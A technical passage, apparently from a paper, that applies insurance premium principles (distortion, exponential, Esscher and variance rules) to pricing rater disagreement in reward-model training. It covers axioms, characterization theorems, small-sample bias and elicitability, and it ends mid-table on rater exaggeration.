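Positive homogeneity removes the main weakness of the exponential principle. On a 1-to-100 scale, B's price at $g(0.2) = 0.25$ is $99 \times 0.25 = 24.75$, the same as A's, so the break-even setting doesn't change. A developer can double every score from a reward model without changing which reply wins. This is useful for automated scores with no natural unit, such as the toxicity scores that AI researchers have applied distortion measures to.

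The weights in a distortion rule depend only on ranks, but the rule applies them to the complaint scores as given. Like the mean, it assumes equal steps between scores. If a complaint of 4 is really ten times as bad as a complaint of 1, the developer has to change the scores.

Ranks don't solve the problem of strict raters either. Suppose one of the eight raters who liked B starts scoring everything a point lower. That rater becomes the most dissatisfied with A but only the third most dissatisfied with B. Under the power rule at $r = 0.861$, A's price rises by 0.138 and B's by 0.104, so B now has the lower price, although nobody's opinion has changed.

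### Pricing when experts disagree

Wang recommends the power rule for ambiguous risks, including those on which experts disagree. In an example from earlier research, an actuary prices warranties on 10,000 computers, with a repair cost of 100 dollars each. Wang uses $r = 0.97$ when the experts agree on the chance of a breakdown and $r = 0.87$ when they don't. The table shows the premium as a multiple of the expected cost:

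| Chance of a breakdown | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.23 | 2.45 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 1.82 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.35 |

For a 1% risk, disagreement raises the premium by about 58%. In the experiment by Cabantous and colleagues, which used a similar risk, the median premium rose by between 50% and 92.5% when the advice was ambiguous.

Wang suggests values of $r$ from 0.96 to 1 for unambiguous risks, 0.80 to 0.89 for moderately ambiguous ones and 0.50 to 0.79 for highly ambiguous ones. B's break-even of 0.861 is in the moderate range. But Wang's experts disagree about a probability, whereas a split among raters is already part of the distribution of complaints, so a developer who lowers $r$ because the raters disagree would count their disagreement twice. Doubt about whether the panel resembles the users is the better reason for a low $r$.

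One such doubt is sampling error, and Wang interprets the adjusted probability as an upper confidence limit. If 20% of ten raters are unhappy, the standard error of that share is 12.6 percentage points, so treating it as 25% allows for only 0.4 standard errors. Under this interpretation, the loading should shrink as the panel grows, as with the exponential principle. To keep the margin at 0.4 standard errors with a thousand raters, a developer would need to raise $r$ to about 0.985. If members of a team prefer different values of $r$, they can average the resulting prices, and this pricing rule is still a distortion principle.

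Under a concave distortion rule, uncertainty about which panel is right can also raise the price. Suppose two panels of ten score the same reply, one with A's pattern of scores and the other with B's. CVaR over the worst 80% is 1 for each panel. When we pool the twenty raters, the worst sixteen have two complaints of 4, ten of 1 and four of 0, so the price rises to $18/16 = 1.125$. Wang considers this extra charge desirable for an insurer that doesn't know which of two loss distributions is correct. The exponential price at its break-even would stay at 1.

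The same example shows why a developer can't train a reward model to predict CVaR the way they would train it to predict a mean. If minimising some loss function gave CVaR, a prediction of 1 would minimise the average loss on each panel and therefore on the pooled panel, but the pooled price is 1.125. Wang and Ziegel prove that the mean and the quantiles are the only distortion measures that can be recovered by minimising an average loss. A developer can instead train a model to predict the share of raters giving each score, and calculate the price from those shares.

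For CVaR there is also a shortcut. Pichler points out that writing it as a minimum is convenient in practice:

$$\text{CVaR}_q[L] = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{q}\,E\big[(L - c)^+\big] \right\}$$

The price is the minimum of the expression over $c$, and the minimizing $c$ is a quantile. A developer who fine-tunes a language model to lower CVaR can adjust $c$ along with the model, and then only has to work with an ordinary average of the complaints above $c$.

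### When the same raters are unhappy twice

Distortion principles do not satisfy independent additivity. Suppose 100 raters score two replies, each with the same pattern of scores as B. Under CVaR over the worst 20%, each reply has a price of 4. If complaints about the two replies are independent, four raters have a total of 8 and 32 raters have a total of 4. The worst 20 are therefore the four raters with 8 and sixteen of those with 4, so the price of the pair is $96/20 = 4.8$, which is less than 8, the sum of the separate prices.

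| Raters upset by the two replies | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 80% | Power, $r = 0.861$ | Exponential, $a = 0.141$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
| Independent groups | 4.80 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| The same people | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| Sum of separate prices | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

CVaR over the worst 80% gives 2.00 in every row because its tail includes everyone who complained. Its premium reflects the spread of complaints about one reply, but not whether the same people complain about both replies. The other distortion rules in the table give a discount when the complaints fall on different people. No distortion rule adds a surcharge when they fall on the same people, because the total complaint is then twice the complaint about one reply. The exponential rule gives 2.47 in that case.

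The difference grows with the number of replies. If ten replies upset the same 20 people, the power rule at its break-even assigns them a total premium of 10, and the exponential rule assigns about 29. Under the power rule, someone's tenth bad reply adds the same amount to the premium as their first, so a developer has no extra reason to help a group that the system keeps failing.

Wang argues that an insurer can't charge more for two comonotone risks together than the sum of their separate premiums, because the customer could buy two policies instead. This argument doesn't apply to raters, since a user whom the system fails repeatedly can't split up the burden. Comonotone additivity is therefore harder to defend as an upper limit on the price than as a ban on discounts.

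Wang also doubts that the rule suits very large losses. An insurer whose losses are small relative to its capacity can take dollars at face value and adjust only the probabilities, but when losses could threaten the insurer, their size matters too. Escobar and Pflug describe Luan's combined rule, which first applies a steepening function to each loss and then weights the results by rank. With an exponential function, this rule would add a surcharge for repeated complaints from the same raters but lose positive homogeneity and comonotone additivity.

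A developer can also apply rank weights to each rater's record, as the economic premium does with exponential weights. In the earlier example, two of ten raters had a total complaint of 10 and the other eight had 2. If we rank raters by these totals, use the power rule's weights and divide the weight equally among tied raters, the two badly served raters get 12.5% of the weight each and the others get about 9.4% each. B's premium is then 1.00 if it upsets both badly served raters, 0.88 if it upsets one of them and one other rater, and 0.75 if it upsets two of the others.

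These weights do not change as the record gets worse. If the two badly served raters' totals rise from 10 to 20, the price of upsetting both stays at 1.00, while the economic premium with $a = 0.1$ rises from 1.43 to 2.41. The fixed weights protect the developer from a strict rater whose complaints accumulate over hundreds of replies, but they give no extra protection to a user whose growing list of complaints is justified.

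## Which properties can hold together

Distortion principles are monotone at every setting but aren't additive for independent replies, while the variance principle is additive for them but isn't always monotone. The table compares the rules by the properties defined earlier, assuming a loading above zero for every rule except the mean. Where a rule has a property only at small settings, the entry gives the largest setting that works for a single reply on a 1-to-5 scale.

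| Property | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Exponential | Esscher | Concave distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at most the largest complaint | Yes | If β ≤ 0.25 | If c ≤ 0.33, ten raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | If β ≤ 0.125 | If c ≤ 0.33, ten raters | Yes | If h ≤ 0.25 | Yes |
| Translation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
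| Independent additivity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | One exception |
| Comonotone additivity | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Subadditivity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Iterativity | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Only the maximum |
| More spread never lowers the price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If h ≤ 0.5 | Yes |

The limits on $\beta$ and $h$ are safe for panels of any size, but the limit on $c$ shrinks as the panel grows.

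Some properties that fail in general still fail in a small setting. For the Esscher principle, Reich proves that $h$ must be zero if the price of even one two-valued loss, such as the complaints about B, scales correctly for even one factor other than 1.

The limits also depend on how many replies the developer prices together. Total complaints about two replies can reach 8, which halves the limit on $\beta$ to 0.0625. B's break-even of 0.078, which is safe for a single reply, is then too high. The Esscher break-even of 0.072 is safe for totals over three replies, where the limit is 0.083, but not over four. An additive rule is most useful for totals, but no positive $\beta$ or $h$ stays safe if the totals can grow without bound.

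### Additive and monotone rules

The exponential principle is additive for independent replies and monotone for totals of any size. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, found all the other rules with both properties. Let $H_a$ be the exponential price at setting $a$, with $H_0$ as the mean, $H_\infty$ as the largest complaint and $H_{-\infty}$ as the smallest. Suppose a rule depends only on the distribution of complaints, prices a certain complaint at its own size, is monotone, and is additive for independent losses. If it can price every bounded loss, it must have the form

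$$H[L] = \int H_a[L]\, d\sigma(a)$$

where $\sigma$ is a set of weights on the settings from $-\infty$ to $\infty$ that add up to 1. In other words, the price is a weighted average of exponential prices. Gerber's theorem had singled out the exponential principle only among rules derived from zero utility.

For example, a developer could give the plain mean a weight of 90.5% and the exponential price at $a = 1.45$ a weight of 9.5%. B's price is then $0.905 \times 0.8 + 0.095 \times 2.90$, or about 1, so this mixture is also at the break-even point. If the mixture gave any weight to negative settings, some panel with a few unusually satisfied raters would get a price below its mean complaint, so a developer who wants the loading never to be negative can use only settings of 0 or above.

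The theorem also determines which averages of Esscher prices are monotone. According to Goovaerts, Kaas and colleagues, Gerber and Goovaerts's 1981 characterization of additive premiums led to averages of this type. An exponential price weights the Esscher prices from $h = 0$ to $h = a$ equally, so in a mixture of exponential prices the Esscher weights never increase as $h$ rises. A single Esscher price with positive $h$ isn't such a mixture, because it has all its weight at that $h$ and none below it.

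### Why only exponential prices remain

The proof uses random noise to compare replies that monotonicity can't rank directly. Suppose four raters give reply F scores of 4, 4, 2 and 1, and reply G scores of 5, 3, 3 and 2. The complaints are then 1, 1, 3 and 4 for F, and 0, 2, 2 and 3 for G. For a rule that depends only on the distribution of complaints, monotonicity ranks two replies only if one has at least as many raters with complaints above every threshold as the other. It can't rank F and G, because F has more raters with complaints above 0 but G has more with complaints above 1.

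Now we toss a fair coin for each rater and reply, and add one point to the complaint if it comes up heads. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen rater's complaint exceeds each threshold.

| Complaint above | F | G | F with coin | G with coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
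| 4 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

With the coin added to both, F is at least as bad as G at every threshold, so a monotone rule can't give F plus the coin a lower price than G plus the coin. The coin is independent of the complaints, so an additive rule adds the same amount for it to both prices. Subtracting that amount gives $H[F] \geq H[G]$ for every rule that is both additive and monotone, even though monotonicity alone can't rank F and G.

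Mu and colleagues prove that some bounded noise of this kind exists whenever one loss has a higher exponential price than another at every setting, including the two extremes. F and G meet this condition. A loss's price therefore depends only on the curve of its exponential prices and can't fall when the whole curve rises. When independent losses are added together, their curves add, and so do their prices. By the Riesz representation theorem, the price must then be a weighted average of the points on the curve.

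Goovaerts, Kaas, Laeven and Tang derived averages of exponential prices in 2004, but from a stronger assumption. They required that if the exponential prices all rank two losses the same way, the rule must rank them that way too. Mu and colleagues showed that ordinary monotonicity and additivity already imply this. A developer can more easily defend ordinary monotonicity, which only requires that a reply's price not fall when raters like it less.

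### Losses without an upper limit

Complaints on a rating scale are bounded, and so is their total over any fixed number of replies. Fewer rules remain if they must also price losses with no upper limit. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019) prove in *Monotone Additive Statistics on Heavy-Tailed Convolution Semigroups* that the mean is then often the only rule that remains.

Their proof adds unbounded noise $Z$ from the Laplace distribution, which has density $\frac{r}{2}e^{-r|x|}$ and an average size of $1/r$. A has a mean complaint of 1 and B of 0.8. If the noise is wide enough, A plus noise exceeds every threshold more often than B plus noise does, even though only B has complaints of 4. The required width follows from comparing the two at thresholds of 4 or more, where the condition becomes

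$$e^r > 0.8 + 0.2e^{4r}$$

This holds for $r$ below 0.141, so the average size of the noise must be above 7.1 points. Any monotone and additive rule that can price this noise must then price A at least as high as B.

The same argument works for any two losses with different means if the noise is wide enough. Comparing B with a complaint that is certain to be 0.81 shows that B's premium can't be more than 0.81. The same comparison at 0.79 shows that it can't be less than 0.79. Closer comparisons force the premium to be exactly 0.8, so the rule can't add a loading.

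This argument doesn't apply to the exponential principle, because that principle gives some Laplace noise an infinite price. The principle ranks A as better only when $a$ is above 0.141, while the noise that makes A rank as worse has $r$ below 0.141. The average of $e^{aZ}$ is infinite whenever $a$ is at least $r$, so the price of the noise can't be subtracted from both sides. If the noise has an upper limit, B plus noise can reach higher values than A plus noise, and the comparison fails at the highest thresholds.

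Some unbounded losses don't cause this problem. A normal distribution has no upper limit, but extreme values become rare so quickly that $E[e^{aL}]$ is finite for every $a$. Mu and colleagues prove that a rule that prices only losses with this property is again an average of exponential prices. The settings must stay within some finite range, which excludes the largest and smallest complaints.

### Where the variance principle comes back

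Fritz and colleagues asked what remains if the rule only has to respect convex order, which compares losses with the same mean, instead of monotonicity. Whitmeyer answered this in August 2026. Consider all losses for which the average of $|L|^p$ is finite, where $p$ is at least 1. Suppose a rule gives each of them a finite price, prices a certain loss at its own size, is additive for independent losses, and never charges less for more spread. Then

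$$H[L] = \begin{cases} E[L] & \text{if } 1 \leq p < 2 \\ E[L] + \beta\,\text{Var}[L] & \text{if } p \geq 2 \end{cases}$$

for some $\beta \geq 0$. The proof again begins with noise. After shifting two bounded losses to have the same mean, Whitmeyer uses an earlier theorem to find noise that puts the one with the smaller variance below the other in convex order. Additivity removes the noise, so the loss with the smaller variance can't have the higher loading.

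Losses with equal variances must have equal loadings. If one had a higher loading, taking $n$ independent copies of each would multiply the difference by $n$. Adding a fixed independent risk to the copies with the lower loading would make their total variance larger, so their total loading would have to be at least as high. But for large $n$, the fixed risk's loading is too small to make up the difference. The loading therefore depends only on the variance, and since both loadings and variances add for independent losses, it must be a multiple of the variance.

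Under these conditions with $p \geq 2$, no other rule can answer Gerber's objection that the variance ignores skewness.

For $p$ below 2, the rule also has to price losses with infinite variance. In Whitmeyer's example, the loss takes values of plus or minus $2^n$, with probabilities that fall quickly enough for the average of $|L|^p$ to be finite but too slowly for the variance to be finite. If we set all values beyond a cutoff to zero, the loss becomes less spread out and has a finite variance, which grows without bound as we raise the cutoff. With any positive $\beta$, the original loss would need a higher price than every one of these truncated losses, so its price could not be finite.

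The two characterizations differ in the losses they cover and in the property they require:

| Losses the rule must price | Additive and monotone | Additive, and more spread never lowers the price |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Averages of exponential prices | Variance, exponential and others |
| Unbounded, with $E[e^{aL}]$ finite for every $a$ | Averages of exponential prices, without the extremes | Variance, exponential and others |
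| All losses with a finite variance | Mean only | Mean plus a multiple of the variance |
| All losses with a finite mean | Mean only | Mean only |

The exponential principle is not listed in the third row because its price is infinite for some losses with finite variance. The variance principle is not in the middle column for bounded losses because, with a fixed $\beta$, it violates monotonicity once losses are large enough.

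The first row fits ratings, which have a fixed range. Reward-model scores have no fixed limits, so which row applies depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. If a developer assumes that each reply's scores follow a normal distribution, the second row applies. If very low scores become rare only as slowly as in the Laplace distribution, the mean is the only additive and monotone rule that covers all such distributions. The developer can make the first row apply by clipping scores to a fixed range. Clipping limits how much a very low score can count, so choosing the clipping point means judging how bad a reply can be.

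### Asking for both kinds of additivity

A developer might want both independent and comonotone additivity, so that a system gains nothing by splitting or combining replies in either case. The theorem of Mu and colleagues covers independent additivity, and that of Wang, Young and Panjer covers comonotone additivity. We can combine the two theorems to find the rules that have both properties.

A monotone rule with comonotone additivity is positively homogeneous, so $H[L] = H[cL]/c$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying the complaints by $c$ has the same effect on an exponential price as changing its setting:

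$$H_a[cL] = c\,H_{ca}[L]$$

Putting this into Mu and colleagues' formula gives

$$H[L] = \int H_{ca}[L]\, d\sigma(a) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

The left side doesn't depend on $c$, so we can make $c$ as small as we like. Every finite setting $ca$ then approaches 0, where the exponential price is the mean. For B, the exponential price is 2.90 at $a = 1.45$, but $c = 0.001$ reduces the setting to 0.00145 and the price to 0.802. The settings $\infty$ and $-\infty$ don't change when we multiply them by $c$. The price must therefore be a weighted average of the smallest complaint, the mean and the largest complaint.

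Requiring a non-negative loading removes the smallest complaint. Suppose 99 of 100 raters have a complaint of 4 and the other has none. The mean is 3.96, so the largest complaint is only 0.04 above it and the smallest is 3.96 below it. To keep the loading from being negative, the weight on the largest complaint would have to be at least 99 times the weight on the smallest. On bigger panels of this kind the required ratio grows without limit, so the smallest complaint can't have any weight. This leaves

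$$H[L] = (1 - \theta)E[L] + \theta \max L$$

with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. This is the exception in the table's distortion column. Its distortion function is $g(s) = \theta + (1 - \theta)s$ for every positive $s$, with a jump at zero because $g(0)$ has to be 0.

A's price is 1 and B's is $0.8 + 3.2\theta$, so A has the lower price once $\theta$ exceeds 0.0625. When $\theta$ is 0.0625 on a panel of ten, the most dissatisfied rater has 15.6% of the weight and each of the others has 9.4%.

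The mean-and-maximum rule also satisfies both lists of axioms that Tsanakas and Desli present as rivals. The first list leads to concave distortion rules. The second list allows a surcharge when risks tend to occur together. Tsanakas and Desli give the exponential principle as the form for the second list, but averages of exponential prices with settings of zero or more satisfy it too. They add that a rule satisfying the second list can't be positively homogeneous, but the mean, the maximum and any mixture of the two are exceptions.

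It does so by charging the sum of the separate prices when the risks tend to occur together. For a panel of 100 and two replies like B, at $\theta = 0.0625$, the total price is 1.75 if the replies upset different people, and 2.00 if they upset either independent groups or the same people. The developer has an incentive to avoid giving even one person both bad replies, but pays no surcharge as more people receive both.

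### One rater sets the loading

The loading, $\theta(\max L - E[L])$, depends only on one extreme score and the mean. It is largest when hardly anyone is dissatisfied, which is a serious drawback for ratings. The table compares it with the exponential loading for replies that get only 1s and 5s, with both rules set at B's break-even.

| Raters with a complaint of 4 | Mean complaint | Loading, mean and maximum | Loading, exponential |
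|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.118 |
| 2 in 10 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 in 10 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 0.278 |
| 9 in 10 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.087 |

With a thousand raters, a reply that one person scored 1 and everyone else scored 5 has a premium of 0.254. A reply that 200 people scored 4 and the rest scored 5 has a premium of 0.250, so the developer would choose the second reply, accepting 200 mild complaints to avoid one severe one. That might be right if the severe complaint reports a dangerous error, but it is hard to justify if the rater disliked a joke or pressed the wrong button.

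This part of the price depends only on the maximum, so it is the same whether 1% or 0.1% of raters give that value. It would differ under a distortion rule without a jump at zero, but that rule would lose independent additivity.

This loss matters more under some rules than others. At B's break-even, the power rule's discount for two independent replies is less than 5%, while the exponential principle's surcharge for upsetting the same people twice is more than 20%. A developer who wants prices that nearly add up in both cases could therefore use the power rule, accepting its discount, and avoid giving one rater control of the loading.

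Exact independence is also rare on a small panel. If two replies each upset two of ten raters, independence would require both replies to upset the same 4% of the panel, or 0.4 raters, so a developer who uses only this panel's ratings would never find two such replies to be independent. The theorem's strong conclusion comes from requiring exact additivity across all bounded distributions, including many that no small panel can produce.

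Adding iterativity leaves even fewer choices. If both of B's unhappy raters are in the same group of five, pricing the groups and then combining them gives

$$0.8 + 2\theta + 1.2\theta^2$$

while pricing all ten raters together gives $0.8 + 3.2\theta$. These are equal only when $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so the only rules left are the mean and the maximum. At $\theta = 0.0625$, the price in stages is 0.93 and the developer would choose B, although pricing everyone together gives a tie with A. The first stage replaces the complaint of 4 with a group price of 1.75, so the second stage no longer has the individual maximum.

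### Additivity for every pair

If prices must add up for every pair of replies, the mean is the only possible price. The five replies like B, each upsetting a different pair of raters, were one case of an argument that works for any reply. Imagine $n$ versions of a reply that rotate its complaints through a panel of $n$ raters, so that each rater has every complaint once, for a total of $nE[L]$. All the versions have the same price, so additivity gives $nH[L] = nE[L]$. This argument doesn't need monotonicity.

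## Estimating the price from few ratings, and raters who exaggerate

The prices so far were calculated as if reply B's ten raters were the whole population. Developers usually hear from fewer people. HelpSteer2 started with three raters per reply, and Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that a preference dataset conventionally has one annotator's choice for each pair. Suppose that 20% of all possible raters would give B a 1, the rest would give it a 5, and the developer can ask only a few of them.

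### Small panels undercharge for disagreement

The simplest estimate puts the sampled complaints into the formula as if they were the whole population. Under the exponential principle with $a = 1$, B's true price is 2.46. With one rater there is no disagreement to measure, so the estimate is that rater's complaint, which averages 0.80. Two raters are both happy 64% of the time, split 32% of the time and both unhappy 4% of the time. The estimates in these cases are 0, 3.33 and 4, and they average 1.22. With three raters the average is 1.51.

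| Raters | Variance, $\beta = 0.078$ | Exponential, $a = 0.141$ | Exponential, $a = 1$ | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 3.68 |
| True price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.46 | 4.00 |

The exponential estimate is too low on average for any uncertain loss, as Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) show in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms from many small samples is below the logarithm of the overall average. In their insurance example, where claims average 2.4 and the true premium at $a = 2$ is 3.27, the estimate was still clearly too low with 500 past claims. The error is smaller for ratings because complaints have an upper limit.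 For B at $a = 1$, it is roughly $1.67/n$ for a large number of raters $n$.

The variance principle has no such bias with two or more raters, if the developer divides by $n - 1$ when calculating the variance. With two raters, the estimated variance is 0 when they agree and 8 when they split. They split 32% of the time, so the estimate averages 2.56, which is correct.

The average of any estimate from $n$ raters is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the unhappy share $p$. When each complaint is 0 or 4, the variance is $16p(1-p)$, so two raters are enough to estimate it correctly on average. The exponential price at $a = 1$ is $\ln(1 + 53.6p)$, which isn't a polynomial, so no estimate from a fixed number of raters can be right on average for every $p$.

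CVaR over the worst 20% performs worst. With three raters, the worst 20% is less than one person, so the estimate is just the largest complaint, and it is 0 the 51% of the time that all three are happy. The estimate is unbiased for a threshold fixed in advance, but choosing the best threshold for each small panel pushes it down, as the table shows. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) instead calls it unbiased if the developer optimises the threshold along with the model.

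The bias doesn't always change an individual choice. Suppose the developer knows that A's price is 1 and asks three people about B. If all three are happy, B's price is 0 under every rule. If even one is unhappy, B's mean complaint is at least 1.33, so the developer would choose A even without a loading. With fewer than four raters, no non-negative loading can change the choice between A and B.

The bias matters more when the developer calculates a price for each reply and trains a reward model on those prices. The model learns the average estimate for similar replies, so training on more replies doesn't correct the error, and the model underprices disagreement.

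A common correction, the bootstrap, draws repeated samples from the data to measure how far the estimate tends to fall short. Sadana and colleagues found that the corrected price is still too low, because cases missing from the original sample can't appear in the repeated ones. They instead fit a distribution with a separate component for the tail. Three ratings of 5 contain no information about B's critics, so the tail would have to be estimated from ratings of other replies.

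Padmakumar and colleagues thought it too expensive to have several people re-annotate existing datasets, so they sampled ten judgements of each pair from a language model. They then trained a reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of two replies when the ten judgements agreed. The correlation between the reward model and human estimates of how people would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers, and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The test had only 150 pairs, and the human estimates were three annotators' guesses of how ten people would split, so this is weak evidence that sampled judgements would include complaints like those of B's two critics.

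### Learning a price from single ratings

A developer can avoid pricing small panels by training the model on individual ratings, using a loss function for which the best prediction is the price. One rating per reply can then be enough, because the model combines information from similar replies. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a quantity elicitable if some loss function has its lowest average exactly when the forecaster reports that quantity. The mean is elicitable because it minimises average squared error.

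The exponential price $c$ is elicitable because $e^{ac}$ is the mean of $e^{aL}$. The developer can train the model to predict $e^{aL}$ with squared error, then take the logarithm and divide by $a$. But this is least accurate for good replies. At $a = 1$, predicting 1.5 when the true average is 1 gives a price of 0.41 instead of 0, while predicting 50.5 instead of 50 changes the price by only 0.01. Squared error treats the two mistakes as equally bad. One of the other loss functions that Gneiting lists for means depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, and here it becomes

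$$e^{a(L-c)} - a(L-c) - 1$$

This penalises errors in the price itself in the same way for good and bad replies. It also gives the same results if the developer shifts all the complaints by a constant.

For the Esscher price, the loss function is

$$e^{hL}(L - c)^2$$

which counts errors on large complaints more heavily. Gneiting proves a general version, in which weighting a loss function by the outcome gives the same quantity for a reweighted distribution. This is the loss function that Zehnwirth criticised.

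If a price is elicitable, pooling two panels that have the same price, in any proportion, leaves that price unchanged. The exponential and Esscher principles meet this condition because they are built from plain averages. The variance fails it, since a panel of all 5s and a panel of all 1s both have a variance of 0, but pooling them equally gives a variance of 4.

*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) counts how many elicitable numbers are needed to recover a quantity, and the variance needs two. A model can predict the mean complaint and the mean squared complaint, and the developer can subtract the square of the mean from the mean square to get the variance. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) shows that adding the two loss functions together is enough to train both predictions. However, small prediction errors can make the calculated variance negative, which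 is impossible for a true variance. For example, a predicted mean of 2 and a predicted mean square of 3.9 give a variance of −0.1.

With two raters per reply, the model can learn the variance directly, because half the squared difference between their complaints equals the variance on average. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives a reason to prefer direct methods, which is that the quantity of interest may depend on the inputs in a simpler way than the quantities needed to calculate it. For example, raters might disagree by about the same amount on every joke, even though the average rating varies a lot from joke to joke.

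Most distortion principles fail the test, as CVaR did with the pooled panels for A and B. Wang and Ziegel explain that comonotone additivity requires the price to be an average over ranks, while elicitability requires a form of averaging over pooled populations, and only the mean fully satisfies both. Quantiles pass because the pooling requirement applies only to panels with equal prices. Three different scores are enough to cause a failure, so a five-point scale doesn't avoid the problem.

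A developer who gives up comonotone additivity can instead use an expectile, which minimises squared error after giving extra weight to complaints above the prediction. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proves that certain expectiles are the only elicitable rules that are anonymous, monotone, subadditive, positively homogeneous and translation invariant. B's price is 1 when complaints above the prediction count $4/3$ times as much as those below it, so $4/3$ is the break-even weight.

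CVaR can still be learned by predicting its quantile alongside it. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) prove in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that a single loss function can recover both. The quantile helps because setting $c$ to it in Pichler's formula makes CVaR the plain average of $c + (L - c)^+/q$.

For B with $q = 0.2$, we can use $c = 0$. A complaint of 4 becomes a training target of 20 and a complaint of 0 stays at 0, so the average target is 4, which is B's true CVaR. For A, the quantile is 1 and every target is 1. If the model used $c = 0$ for A, it would price A at 5. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) uses this kind of joint loss in its training algorithm.

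A model that predicts the share of raters who give each score, as suggested earlier for CVaR, works for all of these prices. But on a five-point scale the model has to learn four numbers per reply instead of one or two, and errors in the predicted shares of rare scores matter most for the rules that weight those scores heavily.

The developer must also test the model with a loss function that matches the intended price. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price and included a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. By average absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than a statistician who knew the true model and forecast the mean. The same can happen with ratings. If a developer checks predictions for B by squared error, the mean of 0.8 has an average error of 2.56, while the correct exponential price of 2.46 has an average error of 5.32, so the developer would reject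 the model that had learned the intended price.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

All these methods need ratings, and comparisons alone may not be enough to estimate even the plain average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of users mildly prefer one reply, $y$, and 30% strongly prefer the other, $y'$. Suppose the majority prefers $y$ by a reward gap of 1 and the minority prefers $y'$ by 4. The average gap is $0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5$, so $y'$ is better on average, but under the Bradley–Terry model $y$ wins 51.7% of comparisons.

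Suppose instead that every user prefers $y$ by 0.07. Then $y$ again wins 51.7% of comparisons. If each user answers once and anonymously, the two populations produce the same data for this pair, although a different reply has the higher average reward in each. The data also can't determine a loading, because one population is deeply divided and the other has no disagreement.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved an early version of this result in 2023, for two replies and two types of user who always choose the one they prefer. They also proposed distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of scores to each reply instead of a single score. Shirali and colleagues later extended the impossibility result to any continuous model of choice, and proved that no method minimising an average loss can consistently estimate the variance of users' reward gaps from anonymous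 comparisons. The spread that distributional preference learning finds in such data therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Standard training also gives the least weight to the people with the most severe complaints, whom a loading is meant to protect. Aouad and colleagues show that, when differences between replies are normally distributed, it in effect weights each user by the average of $p(1-p)$ over pairs, where $p$ is the user's probability of choosing the first reply. For a single pair, a user with a reward gap of 1 has a weight of about 0.20, and a user with a gap of 4 has a weight of about 0.018.

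Their alternative, the sign estimator, considers only which reply has the higher score, so it follows the majority on each pair. If users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, it recovers the average ranking. In a simulation built from digital copies of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true ranking from 12% to 8%, without assuming symmetry. But a small group with severe complaints makes the distribution asymmetric. In the example above, the majority still picks $y$ and prefers B to A.

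Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps distinguish the divided population from the one where everyone is nearly indifferent. A random user asked twice, with independent answers, would choose $y$ both times 37% of the time in the divided population and 27% of the time in the other. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of comparisons to estimate the variance of the reward gap. They don't need to ask anyone the same question twice, because they train a model on linked answers to different questions and then apply it to a repeated one. Their formula is an approximation that is poor for strong preferences. For the divided population, it gives a variance of 1.9, while the true variance is 5.25.

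Shirali and colleagues also consider the best possible data, with one comparison from every type of user on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when all types agree, the odds that they agree on $y$ are $e$ raised to the sum of their reward gaps. A developer can therefore learn the average reward from the unanimous cases alone. With more than three types, and under mild conditions on the form of the loss function, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right policy must discard every case with disagreement. In a test with three simulated types of user, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, which uses all the data but takes more resources.

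Even separate reward models leave each type's zero point unknown. Aouad and colleagues set it by assuming an outside option that everyone values at 0. For a chatbot, this could be a standard refusal, but some people mind refusals more than others.

### How far one rater can move the price

Ratings avoid these problems but give each rater more power. On B's panel of ten, each unhappy rater has 10% of the weight under the mean. Under the exponential principle, that share rises to about 15% at $a = 0.141$ and 47% at $a = 1$.

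Now suppose nine raters give a reply a 5 and the tenth thinks it deserves a 3 but reports a 1.

| Rule | Price with an honest 3 | Price with an exaggerated 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
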